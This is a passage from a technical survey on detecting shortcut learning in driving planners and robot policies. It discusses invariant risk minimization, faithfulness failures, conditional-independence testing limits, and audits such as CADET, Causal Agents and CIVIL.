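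Testers don't need the whole causal graph to decide whether an edit changes the correct turn, and the graph might not be enough anyway. If it has arrows from the lamp and another signal to the correct turn, it doesn't show which signal takes priority when they disagree. A graph is most useful when it rules out an influence. If the lamp has no influence on the correct turn, every edit that changes only the lamp preserves that turn, so the tester doesn't have to judge each one separately.

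### Too few environments, or too similar

If the lamp sometimes disagrees with the arrow, the recordings can distinguish the two worlds. Researchers have studied how much variation invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs to do this. IRM, a training method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies the idea behind invariant causal prediction to networks that learn their own features from raw input. The network maps an input x to a representation φ(x), from which a final layer w makes a prediction. Training aims for a representation for which the same w is optimal in every training environment. This should exclude any cue whose link to the answer varies, because the best weight on that cue would differ between environments.

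Finding such a representation exactly is difficult, so the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss L_e of each environment e:

minimise Σ_e [ L_e(φ) + λ (dL_e(w·φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

Here φ(x) is the prediction, a single number, and w rescales it. The derivative is zero if a small rescaling would not reduce the loss in that environment. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

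In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model with two possible labels, normally distributed features and unlimited data from each environment. Some of the features have an unstable relation to the label. When the input is a linear mixture of all the features and there are more environments than unstable features, invariant risk minimization (IRM) finds the predictor that uses only stable features, except in some degenerate cases. With as many environments as unstable features, or fewer, IRM's optimal solution uses unstable features, provided that their averages in the different environments are linearly independent.

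Unstable cues can combine into a feature that looks invariant. Suppose two unstable cues average 3 and 1 before a right turn in one building, and 1 and 3 in another. Before a left turn, the signs are reversed, and the noise is always the same. The sum of the cues averages 4 before a right turn in both buildings, so it looks invariant. A third building where both cues average 1 before a right turn would show that it isn't, because the sum would average only 2 there. But camera images probably contain many more unstable features than a tester has environments.

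More environments may not be enough when the relation between features and input is non-linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses the unstable features on very few training inputs, at most about four in a million with 100 unstable features and one choice of the constants in their theorem. In an environment that differs enough from all the training environments, the same predictor uses those features on nearly every input. The theorem doesn't show that training would produce this predictor, but it does show that a low penalty in the training environments is poor evidence about a very different one.

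The practical version of IRM can also fail on a much simpler problem, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, demonstrate. The label and two features, X1 and X2, each take the value +1 or −1. X1 disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in every environment. X2 disagrees with it in 20% of cases in one training environment and 25% in the other. The results below are for unlimited data, with the penalty in the practical version at full strength:

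| Method | Output when X1 = 1 and X2 = 1 | Output when X1 = 1 and X2 = −1 | Loss in the training environments | Loss when X2 disagrees in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

Changing X2 moves the output of the practical version by 0.67, compared with 0.49 for ordinary training, so the method designed to remove the unstable feature increased reliance on it. The penalty depends on only one number per environment, and for some predictors that use X2, that number is zero in every environment. Adding environments in which X2 disagrees in fewer than 28% of cases doesn't help. However, all three predictors would choose the same label for every input, because their outputs differ in size but not in sign. When the researchers trained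 neural networks on a version of this problem with coloured digits, the practical version did about as badly as ordinary training, but not worse.

Exact IRM needs only two different environments in this example. Whether two are enough in other problems depends on how the unseen environments relate to the observed ones. Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two are enough if the inputs and labels take finitely many values and their probabilities are an analytic function of some underlying settings. An analytic function's values over a small range determine its values everywhere. If the function is only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the pattern can change outside the observed range. Recordings from inside that range can't show which case applies.

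Sampling error is also a problem. In another of their examples, X1 disagrees with the label in exactly 25% of cases in three environments, and the method correctly relies on X1. When they changed these rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and the rates for X2 by similarly small amounts, the practical version of the method at full strength ignored both features and always output zero.

### Causes that leave no correlation

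Many causal searches depend on faithfulness, which fails when the effects of a cause cancel out. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, illustrate such a failure with three variables:

X2 = a₁₂X1 + N2,

X3 = a₁₃X1 + a₂₃X2 + N3,

where X1 has variance 1 and the noise terms N2 and N3 are independent of it and of each other. The covariance of X1 and X3 is then

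Cov(X1, X3) = a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃.

Let X1 be the slope of the road, X2 the throttle and X3 the speed of a car with cruise control. One unit of slope directly slows the car by 1, so a₁₃ = −1. The controller responds with 2 units of throttle, each of which adds 0.5 to the speed. The covariance between slope and speed is −1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0, although the slope affects the speed both directly and through the throttle. A search that takes zero correlation to mean no causal link would drop the slope. A tester who relied on this search might then wrongly conclude that a policy that responds to hills is using a shortcut.

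Changing only the slope would not reveal the link either, because the throttle would compensate. The tester would also have to hold the throttle fixed. Mazaheri and colleagues prove that such joint interventions can identify the graph despite these cancellations if there are no hidden common causes and the experimenter can set enough variables at once. They tested the approach on synthetic data because they had no real datasets with interventions on that scale.

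Exact cancellations are rare in one mathematical sense. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) proves that, among all the probability models that fit a given causal graph, the faithful ones form an open and dense set. An arbitrarily small change can therefore make any unfaithful model faithful, and a faithful model stays faithful under small enough changes.

This is less reassuring with limited data, because a near-cancellation can look like an exact one. If the correlation between the slope and the speed were 0.01, a standard test at the 5% level would need about 78,000 independent observations to detect it 80% of the time. Ruling out near-cancellations by assumption can be restrictive even with three variables, according to *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012).

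Control systems also produce cancellations by design. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller that adjusts its output O to keep a quantity P at a target value of zero despite a disturbance D:

dO/dt = −100P, P = O + D.

The controller responds only to P, and D reaches it only through P. Yet O had a correlation of 0.002 with P and −0.999 with D. The correlation between D and P was 0.043, also indistinguishable from zero in these simulations. The pattern remains when the settings vary, but it depends on the type of controller. This one keeps adjusting its output until the error is gone. If the output were simply proportional to the error, with O = −100P, then P would equal D/101, which is tiny but perfectly correlated with D.

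Kennaway's example is relevant to recordings of drivers and robots because they often hold a speed or position steady. A tester who looked at the correlations would conclude that the controller responds to the disturbance and ignores P, which is the opposite of the truth. The tester could find the link by comparing P with the rate of change of O, but would have to know to make that comparison.

A cause can also be uncorrelated with its effect when it works only in combination with another cause. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) gives the example of a general who sends a one-bit message through two lieutenants, one of whom is a traitor. The general can give one lieutenant a random bit and the other the same bit to send 0 or the opposite bit to send 1. Neither bit alone gives any information about the message, but changing either one changes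 the message.

### Why no independence test works for all data

The searches also need to test whether two variables are independent once a third is known. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no such test can work for every distribution if the third variable is continuous, as distance is. Suppose a test gives false alarms at most 5% of the time for every distribution (with a density) in which the two variables are independent given the third. It will then detect any real dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size, which is no better than declaring a dependence at random in 5% of cases.

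The theorem also applies to tests of invariance, since the environment can be one of the variables. For example, testing whether drivers in two cities brake the same way at the same distance means testing whether braking is independent of the city, given the distance.

No two recorded distances are exactly equal, so a test has to compare braking at similar distances. In principle, the later decimal places of each distance could indicate the city, and braking could depend on those digits. Braking would then depend on distance alone, but the recordings would look as if drivers braked differently in each city.

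Real drivers probably don't behave like this, and a test can work well if it assumes that braking changes smoothly with distance. Shah and Peters propose a test that predicts each of the two variables from the third and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. For the test to be valid, the product of the two mean squared errors must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of observations. With 10,000 observations and mean squared errors of 0.001 each, the product is 0.000001, well below the 0.0001 given by 1/n. The test can't detect a dependence that leaves the errors uncorrelated.

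The theorem does not apply if the third variable takes only a few values, because the tester can make a separate comparison for each value. The tester can also solve the problem if they know the distribution of one variable given the third. A tester who sets a cue at random knows this distribution, which is an advantage of controlled experiments such as the T-maze experiment.

### What recordings or a robust agent can identify

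Under stronger assumptions, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove in *Causal learning with the invariance principle* that a base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to identify the whole causal graph, whatever the number of variables. They assume that each variable is a function of its parents and its own noise. The functions can take any invertible form and stay the same in every environment, while the distribution of the noise changes.

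Suppose that X1 causes X2, and let s₂ be the noise in X2. The method takes the logarithm of the probability density of the data in each environment and finds its derivative with respect to x₂. Subtracting the derivative in auxiliary environment e from the derivative in the base environment removes a term that depends only on the causal functions. The difference is

Δ_e = (∂s₂/∂x₂) × d/ds₂ [log p₀(s₂) − log p_e(s₂)],

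where p₀ and p_e are the densities of the noise. The factor ∂s₂/∂x₂ may depend on both variables, but it is the same for both auxiliary environments and cancels in the ratio Δ₁/Δ₂. The ratio therefore depends only on the noise in X2 and is independent of X1. Under the assumptions, the corresponding ratio for x₁ is not independent of X2, so the asymmetry shows which variable is the effect.

Montagna and Locatello tested an algorithm based on this idea on synthetic data, with 3,000 observations per environment. Its average error was about 0.1 with 3 variables and 0.3 with 20, where 0 means it recovered a correct causal order. Four methods designed for a single environment did no better than random guessing. The researchers describe their algorithm mainly as a check on the theory.

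The theorem doesn't contradict the warehouse example, because the lamp there has no noise of its own that could keep it from matching the arrow. The theorem requires recordings in which the noise in every variable, including the expert's action, changes between environments, whereas the linear version of invariant causal prediction requires the noise in the action to have the same distribution in every environment.

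*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) starts with a capable agent instead of recordings. Its theorem concerns local interventions, which change a variable without reference to the others, for example by moving an object a fixed distance. The agent knows which intervention has taken place. If it chooses optimally after all such interventions and all random mixtures of them, then for almost all tasks of the kind the paper studies, it must have learned a causal model of everything that influences its utility, the measure of how well it does.

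The proof shows how an observer could extract this model from the agent's choices. Suppose one intervention makes braking better than driving on by 3 units of utility, and another makes it worse by 1 unit. If the first occurs with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, braking is the better choice when 3q > 1 − q, or q > 0.25. An observer who sees the agent switch to braking at q = 0.25 learns the ratio of the two effects. Many such switching points determine the graph and its probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the observer gets an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

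A tester can check only some of the assumptions behind these two theorems:

| Theorem | Assumption | Can a tester check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Montagna and Locatello | The noise in every variable changes enough between environments | Partly: the data can reveal some violations |
| | The causal functions are the same in every environment | Not from the recordings alone |
| | There are no hidden common causes or selection effects | Only with knowledge of how the data arose |
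| | There are no causal loops | Often, if the recordings show the order of events |
| | The functions are invertible and the data are faithful | Not in general |
| Richens and Everitt | The agent does well after every local intervention | Only if the correct actions are known |
| | The agent's decision doesn't affect its environment | Yes, but it is false for most control tasks |
| | The utility is known, and the best policy depends on the environment | Usually, if the designer has specified the task |

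The condition about decisions excludes driving, because braking changes what the car encounters next. Richens and Everitt expect they could extend the theorem to such tasks. A tester would still have to establish that the agent is robust before drawing any conclusion from the theorem. That requires knowing the correct action after each intervention, which was also the missing information in the warehouse.

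### Edits that change more than the intended cue

Even a tester who knows the correct action for every edited input can misjudge a policy, because edits are rarely perfect. Repainting a floor may also change the light that falls on the goal. Suppose the policy's steering is w_u u + w_v v, and an edit that should only increase v by 1 also increases u by 0.3. The tester will measure a change of

w_v + 0.3w_u.

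If the policy uses only u, with w_u = 1 and w_v = 0, it will appear to rely on v with strength 0.3. If w_u = −1 and w_v = 0.3, the two effects cancel and v will appear to have no influence. A tester who can also change u alone can estimate w_u and subtract u's contribution, but only if they know how much u changed in the original edit and the policy responds roughly linearly. If u is relevant, the edit may also have changed the correct action.

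Some features can't vary independently of each other, such as the previous action and the speed revealed by an earlier observation in Wen and colleagues' robot tasks.

Edited inputs may also be unlike anything the policy has seen. Better image editing can remove blurred edges and impossible shadows, but if two cues agreed throughout training, any input in which they disagree is unfamiliar. Training did not directly constrain the policy's action on such inputs. Its response is still useful evidence if the cues might disagree when the robot is in use, but it is weaker evidence about how the policy handles ordinary inputs. Some edited inputs may not have a single correct action, as with the speed reading of zero in the tests of VAD.

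### Cues that matter only in combination

A policy may use a shortcut only when a second cue is present. Suppose the warehouse is in world 1, where the arrow determines the correct turn. The policy follows the arrow when the main lights are on and the lamp when they are off. The tester starts with both signals pointing right and the lights on, then makes these edits:

| Edit | Correct turn | Policy's turn |
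|---|---|---|
| None | Right | Right |
| Lamp points left | Right | Right |
| Main lights off | Right | Right |
| Arrow points left | Left | Left |
| Lamp points left and main lights off | Right | Left |

The policy passes every test that changes only one thing. When the tester switches off the lights, the policy follows the lamp, but it still passes because the lamp agrees with the arrow. The fault appears only when the tester changes the lamp and switches off the lights in the same test.

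With 20 cues, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Testing each group separately would take a long time, but the tester can set all the cues at random in every trial. If each cue changes with probability 1/2, any given pair changes together in a quarter of the trials on average. The probability that 50 trials never include this pair is 0.75⁵⁰, less than one in a million. But if the fault requires five particular changes at once, the probability of missing it is (31/32)⁵⁰, or about 20%. Random combinations also produce stranger scenes and make it harder to trace a failure to the cues that caused it.

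### Fifty trials without a failure

Suppose the policy passes all 50 trials of a test. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

At 95% confidence, the clean result therefore rules out only failure rates above about 6%. The upper limit after n trials with no failures is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. In Gerigk and colleagues' coloured-cup test, SmolVLA never followed the misleading colour in 40 swapped trials, which is compatible with a shortcut rate of up to about 7%.

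The limit is higher if the tester wants to be confident about several cues at once. With 20 cues and 50 clean trials for each, a Bonferroni correction raises the limit to about 11% per cue.

Repeated trials may also provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. If the tester runs a deterministic policy ten times in each of five simulated scenes, and each scene is identical every time, the fifty runs count as only five independent trials, and the limit is 45%.

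The calculation applies only to the conditions the tester sampled. If the main lights were on in all 50 trials, the result sets no limit on the failure rate with the lights off. Suppose the robot spends 10% of its working time in the dark and fails every time there. If it fails 5.8% of the time otherwise, its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 5.8% + 10% ≈ 15%. More trials with the lights on could give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in those conditions, but would not reveal the failures in the dark.

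## Audits that judge relevance by outside knowledge

If a shortcut agrees with the right action in every recording, the recordings can't show that it is a shortcut, so the tester has to find out from another source which cues matter. For a car, physics supplies part of the answer, because a mailbox behind the kerb won't collide with anything. For other tasks, the tester can ask people which objects matter, or train a second model to predict what people would say. These sources can only establish which cues are relevant, so the tester still has to measure by experiment which cues the policy relies on.

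### Scoring objects by geometry

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, a manuscript by authors at the car maker Geely, describe an audit for driving planners that have already finished training. Many planners keep a separate set of numbers for each vehicle or pedestrian they detect, so a tester can remove one object and leave the rest of the scene alone. The audit has four steps:

1. Remove an object, run the planner again and measure how far the planned path moves. Divide this by the largest such movement in the scene to get the object's influence I, between 0 and 1.
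2. Calculate from geometry how plausible it is that the object could affect the car. This is ρ, also between 0 and 1.
3. Combine the two numbers into a score that is high when I is high and ρ is low.
4. Flag the object if its score is above 0.5. The tester can then hide the flagged objects and let the planner plan again.

The plausibility is

ρ = c × max(π, τ) × ω.

Here c is the detector's confidence that the object exists, and π is the overlap between the car's path and the object's present and predicted positions. The weight ω depends on the object's type and is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. The urgency τ rises towards 1 as a collision gets closer and is zero for an object that isn't on a collision course.

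The score is

score = I × (1 − ρ) × (1 + λσ),

where σ measures how much the object's influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain, and λ sets the weight of that variation. If ρ is 0.6 or more, the audit sets the score to zero, so it never flags an object that geometry rates as a plausible hazard.

In the benchmark described below, the average mailbox has an influence of 0.84 and a plausibility of 0.06. Ignoring σ, its score is 0.84 × 0.94 ≈ 0.79, so the audit flags it. The average vehicle in or entering the car's path has an influence of 0.76, but its score is zero because its plausibility is 0.78. The average tree is as implausible a hazard as the mailbox, but its influence is only 0.01, so it scores about 0.01.

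Dividing by the largest movement in the scene can give a high score to an object that barely affects the planned path. Suppose a street contains only two parked cars, and removing the first moves the path by 2 cm while removing the second moves it by 1 cm. The first car then has an influence of 1, and the audit flags it even though 2 cm hardly matters. A tester should therefore report the original distances as well as the scores.

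### A benchmark with planted shortcuts

Real recordings don't come with a list of a planner's shortcuts, so Guo and colleagues generated 400 artificial scenes in sunny, rainy and night-time conditions. They tested a mock planner, which uses fixed rules instead of a trained network. It brakes for vehicles and pedestrians in its path, and is more cautious with pedestrians at night and with vehicles that cut in during rain. The researchers also gave it two shortcuts, so that it brakes for roadside mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards only in sunny conditions.

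Each set of scenes contains about 1,790 objects, of which about 265 are shortcuts. In the table, precision is the share of flagged objects that are shortcuts, and recall is the share of shortcuts that the method flags. The figures are averages over five randomly generated sets.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Share of all objects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence alone | 0.34 | 0.92 | 38% |
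| Implausibility alone | 0.19 | 0.91 | 67% |
| Invariance test | 0.11 | 0.20 | 27% |
| Combined score | 0.95 | 0.89 | 13% |

Testing for influence alone finds about 244 of the 265 shortcuts but also flags more than 400 other objects, mostly vehicles and pedestrians that the planner is right to brake for. Testing for implausibility alone avoids those but flags every roadside tree, even though the planner ignores them.

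The invariance test flags influential objects if the average influence of their type differs between sun, rain and night. The mailboxes pass because the planner brakes for them equally in all three. The test catches the billboards, but it also flags pedestrians and vehicles that cut in, because their influence differs for good reason at night or in rain.

This result provides little evidence about invariant causal prediction, which tests whether the *correct* action has a stable relation to a set of features. The benchmark tests whether the *planner's* response to a type of object is stable. A planner can respond to a shortcut with perfect consistency, and a sensible response can change with the weather.

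The combined score misses shortcuts on which the planner relies only weakly, and mailboxes close enough to the lane to have intermediate plausibility. It also sometimes wrongly flags a slow, distant vehicle before its movement shows that it will cut in. Adding noise to the objects' positions, speeds and confidence values lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.92 to 0.90.

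These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers decided which objects were shortcuts when they placed them beside the road, and the plausibility formula also depends on whether an object is beside the road, so the labels and the score use the same idea of relevance. The benchmark shows that the formula can separate justified from unjustified reliance when an object's position correctly indicates its relevance, but not how often it does so in real traffic. A mock planner with two clear-cut rules is also easier to audit than a network whose reliance may spread over many objects.

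### Stability scores that are perfect by construction

Guo and colleagues also tested whether hiding the flagged objects makes the planner more stable. One way to measure this is to delete all the implausible objects, record how far the plan moves, and subtract the average movement from 1. A score of 1 would mean that implausible objects have no effect on the plan.

Such an audit fails if the repair and the test choose objects by the same rule. Let M be the objects that the repair hides and D the objects that the test deletes. The test compares the plan made without M to the plan made without M and D. If every object in D is also in M, the two plans are identical and the score is exactly 1, however bad the rule is. For example, a repair that hides all blue objects will score 1 on a test that deletes all blue objects, even if the planner should have stopped for a blue car.

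To avoid this, the researchers insert a new object to the side of the road and run the whole process, including the audit, with and without it. They also measure how often the plan changes in the right direction when a relevant object changes, for instance when the vehicle ahead brakes:

| Objects hidden from the planner | Stability when implausible objects are deleted | Stability when a new object is inserted | Correct response to relevant changes |
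|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| All influential objects | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| All implausible objects | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Objects with a high combined score | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Hiding all influential objects makes the planner look stable because it then responds to very little. The last column shows the damage, as the changing edits did in earlier experiments.

In the table, hiding all implausible objects gives slightly higher stability than using the combined score, and the same response to relevant changes. The simpler rule is therefore at least as good a repair for this mock planner, although it hides 67% of the objects instead of 13%. The combined score has the advantage of identifying the objects on which this particular planner relies. The insertion test is also not completely independent of the audit, because the new object is always outside the car's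 path, where most objects are rated irrelevant based on geometry.

### The audit of a trained planner

The researchers then audited SparseDrive, a publicly available planner, on 81 frames of real driving from nuScenes. The frames contained 4,016 detected objects. Removing an object with a plausibility of at least 0.6 changed the plan by 4.6% on average, compared with 0.5% for an object with a plausibility below 0.2. By this measure, relevant objects had about 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones.

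Guo and colleagues also identified the most influential irrelevant object in each frame. These objects changed the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as a typical relevant object, and they conclude that reliance on irrelevant objects is "occasionally severe". However, this compares a maximum with an average. A frame had about 40 irrelevant objects, and the largest of 40 varying numbers is usually well above their mean. A fairer comparison would be between the most influential irrelevant object and the most influential relevant object in the same frame.

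The combined effect of the irrelevant objects may matter more. When Guo and colleagues deleted all of them at once, the plan moved by about 0.113, more than twice the average effect of removing one relevant object. Hiding the flagged objects first reduced the shift only to 0.104. Most of the effect therefore came from objects the audit had not flagged, perhaps because each had too little influence alone. Part of the effect could also have arisen because a nearly empty scene is unfamiliar to the policy. The researchers plan to add a test for shortcuts spread over many objects.

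Hiding the flagged objects raised the average open-loop error from 0.89 m to 0.96 m. Guo and colleagues take this small change as evidence that displacement error doesn't reflect what a planner relies on. They may well be right, since a car's own speed explains so much of the error, but this experiment is weak support. The stability score rose by only 0.009, so there was little change for the error to reflect. The audit of SparseDrive also had to use the circular version of the stability score, because nobody has labelled the irrelevant objects in these frames.

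The error went up by 8%, which suggests that some of the hidden objects may have helped the planner. For example, a row of parked cars can show where the road bends, even though parked cars can't hit a moving car.

### When geometry gives the wrong answer

Guo and colleagues write that hiding flagged objects cannot remove a true cause. This holds only if plausibility is judged correctly, and the formula can fail in two dangerous cases.

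Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, waiting to cross. They are outside the car's path, so π = 0, and they aren't moving, so τ = 0. The weight for pedestrians then multiplies zero, so the plausibility is zero however large the weight is. If the planner slows down for the pedestrian and their influence is 0.9, the score is 0.9. The audit flags this sensible precaution as a shortcut, and the repair makes the planner ignore the pedestrian.

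In the other case, a pedestrian is directly in front of the car on a dark road. The detector is only 30% confident, so c = 0.3. With π = 1 and a weight of 1, the plausibility is 0.3, and an influence of 0.9 gives a score of 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63. The audit flags this pedestrian as well, because the formula treats low confidence that an object exists as evidence that the object doesn't matter.

A tester could correct both faults by leaving confidence out of the formula and extending the area in which pedestrians count as plausible hazards. But someone would have to decide how far to extend it, and that depends on what pedestrians tend to do, which can't be learned from geometry alone.

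### Asking people which road users matter

People can take likely behaviour into account. For *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Google and the self-driving car company Waymo asked people to watch 20-second driving scenes and mark every road user who mattered to the self-driving car, meaning anyone whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. The instructions included anyone whose *potential* actions a driver would respond to, so a pedestrian at the kerb should count.

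Five people labelled each scene. The researchers counted a road user as relevant if at least one labeller did, because they preferred to include too many rather than miss any. Even so, only 13% of road users counted as relevant. Of these, 24% were marked by only one labeller, so people often disagreed about less obvious cases.

The researchers used the labels to test models that predict the path of the self-driving car. Each model predicts six paths, and its error is the average distance between the car's actual path and the closest of the six. Removing all the irrelevant road users should leave the correct path unchanged. For one model, MultiPath++, the removal raised the average error only from 0.376 m to 0.395 m, but this small rise partly reflects the 43% of scenes where the error fell, offsetting increases elsewhere. The average absolute change was 0.141 m, or 37.5% of the original error.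 Across all the models, this percentage ranged from 25% to 38%.

Removing most of the traffic also creates unusually empty scenes. To control for the number of road users removed, the researchers deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones. The average change was then 0.051 m, compared with 0.145 m for removing the relevant ones and 0.131 m for removing all the irrelevant ones. The models therefore responded more to a relevant road user than to an irrelevant one. Much of the sensitivity to the full removal seems to come from the number of deletions, but this doesn't show whether the models were reacting to unfamiliar scenes or relying on many small shortcuts.

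Some predictions broke the rules of the road after the irrelevant vehicles were removed. One model predicted a right turn in the middle of a straight road. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the models may have inferred the drivable area from other vehicles instead of using the map in their input. Relying on those vehicles is a shortcut when the map is accurate, but they would be useful evidence if the map were missing or out of date.

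### What human labels miss

The labelling instructions deliberately left out chains of influence. If the self-driving car is behind a queue of five cars and the first one brakes, the labellers only had to mark the car directly in front. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example in which an elderly person makes a second pedestrian change course and get in the way of a third. The elderly person affects the third pedestrian's path without coming near it, and a labeller could easily overlook this.

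Rahimi and colleagues also found that road users who are irrelevant individually can matter together. They simulated scenes with 8 to 18 pedestrians, then removed some of them and ran each scene again to see whether a chosen pedestrian's path changed. Removing more than two people who had made no difference on their own often changed it. Some of the changes in Roelofs and colleagues' experiment may therefore have been correct responses, because removing every "irrelevant" road user could have changed the right path to take.

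A simulation gives an exact answer for each removal, but only according to its own rules. The simulated pedestrians avoid collisions and follow leaders, and they don't glance at a phone or hesitate at a kerb. Removing one person at a time has another weakness, which Roelofs and colleagues point out. If two pedestrians are blocking the road, removing either one makes no difference because the car still has to stop for the other. The three standards therefore disagree about quite ordinary situations:

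| Situation | Geometric score | Human labels | Removing one road user at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian waits at the kerb | Irrelevant | Relevant | Relevant if the simulated driver slows down |
| The first of five cars in a queue brakes | Relevant if it is in the car's path | Not normally marked | Relevant if the braking reaches the last car |
| Two pedestrians block the road | Both relevant | Both relevant | Neither relevant |

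The CADET audit also removes one object at a time, so, like the single-cue tests in the T-maze example, it can miss overlapping cues. If either of two neighbouring mailboxes is enough to make a planner brake, the audit will give both an influence of zero and flag neither.

A tester can use such disagreements to decide which cases need a closer look. If both geometry and human labels mark an object as irrelevant but the planner depends on it, that is good evidence that the planner relies on a shortcut. If the two differ, someone should examine the scene before hiding the object from the planner.

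### Features that people mark for a robot

Geometry is less useful for household tasks, where an object can matter because of its colour or what it indicates. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) therefore ask the people who demonstrate a task to identify what they are paying attention to. The demonstrators stick small printed markers on important objects and name others aloud, as in "pick up the cup". A vision model finds these objects in the camera images, and the method blacks out everything else.

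The robot first learns the task from the blacked-out images. A second network then learns to extract the same features from the complete images, so the robot doesn't need markers or spoken explanations when it works alone.

In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block that was always on the left or right of the table during training. After 120 demonstrations, it almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while robots trained by the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers also planted misleading cues in tasks for a physical robot. During training, for instance, a can of tomatoes was always present when the robot had to stir vegetables, and a bottle of sauce when it had to scoop meat. When these pairings no longer held, robots trained with the human explanations succeeded more often than those trained by two other methods.

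Explaining the demonstrations took little time. Ten people each had five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each gave about 9 demonstrations when explaining them with markers and speech, and about 11 without explanations. The robot did better with the explained demonstrations. Eight of the ten people had worked with robots before, so others might find it harder to judge what information a robot needs.

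The simulated tasks also show why a list of relevant objects can't be transferred from one task to another. All three take place in the same scene, which has a light bulb in the corner:

| Task | Correct action when the light is on | Correct action when the light is off |
|---|---|---|
| Picking | Pick up the red block | Pick up the red block |
| Sliding | Open the drawer | Move the sliding door |
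| Stacking | Put the red block on the blue one | Put the red block on the pink one |

A policy that changes its action with the light is using a shortcut in the picking task, but the other two tasks require it to respond to the light. If a tester hid the bulb in the sliding task because it had been irrelevant to picking, the robot would have to guess between the drawer and the door. It would be right about half the time if the light was on in half the scenes.

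Designers make the same kind of judgement when deciding which changes a policy should ignore. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with altered versions of the same recordings, changing the viewpoint, surroundings or image quality but not the task. They then swapped the camera views associated with two groups of tasks. The ordinary policy never completed the requested task and scored 0.73 on a measure of how often it did the task associated with the view. The new policy completed 58% of the requested tasks and scored 0.05. This is a clear improvement where the viewpoint is irrelevant, but Dai and colleagues warn that varying colours or leaving out the background can confuse a robot if the user wants it to respond to the colours or background.

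People may also leave out cues they use without noticing. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that subconscious visual cues are hard to put into words. Someone might name the cup and the coffee machine but not the jar between them, because they steer around it without thinking. The method would then black out the jar in training, and an auditor with the same list would treat the robot's detour around it as a fault.

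### Relevance predicted by another model

Marking the relevant objects by hand for every new task is slow, but a model can learn to do it. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on images in which people had marked the robot and the objects relevant to an instruction. Given a new image and instruction, the network predicts a mask with values near 1 for relevant areas and near 0 for the rest. While a robot policy trains, an additional penalty encourages the policy to attend to the areas the mask marks as relevant.

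The researchers tested π0.5 on eight simulated tasks, with and without three to five unrelated objects on the table. They also measured how closely the policy's attention matched masks drawn by a person, where 1 is a perfect match. The success rates below are averages over the eight tasks:

| | Ordinary training | Training with predicted masks |
|---|---|---|
| Attention match, usual scene | 0.170 | 0.934 |
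| Attention match, extra objects | 0.159 | 0.916 |
| Success, usual scene | 83% | 88% |
| Success, extra objects | 41% | 71% |

Matching the masks was part of the training objective, so the rise in attention match is limited evidence that the masks helped. A stability test that uses the same rule as the repair has a similar weakness. The success rates show more clearly that the masks helped. On a physical robot, the average success rate over five tasks with distracting changes to the scene rose from 27% to 53%.

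Attention also explains little about when the policies fail. With ordinary training, the attention match was almost the same in both kinds of scene (0.170 and 0.159), but the extra objects halved the success rate. With the masks, the match stayed above 0.9 while success fell by 17 percentage points. A tester who relied on the match to predict robustness would have expected almost no drop in either case. The extra objects were placed at random, so some failures may have happened because an object blocked the arm.

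Sun and colleagues warn that the predicted masks inherit the biases of the people who drew the originals. The masks may also be wrong when relevance is ambiguous, when one object hides another, or when a scene differs from those in the training data. In one of their tests, the robot had to put a folded garment in a cabinet and close the door. The cabinet's right-hand door had been closed throughout training, and the researchers opened it for the test as an irrelevant distraction. The robot succeeded 53% of the time with the masks and 23% without them. But the open door may not be irrelevant, because it can get in the way of the arm, and a person who asks a robot to put clothes away and close the cabinet might expect it to close both doors.
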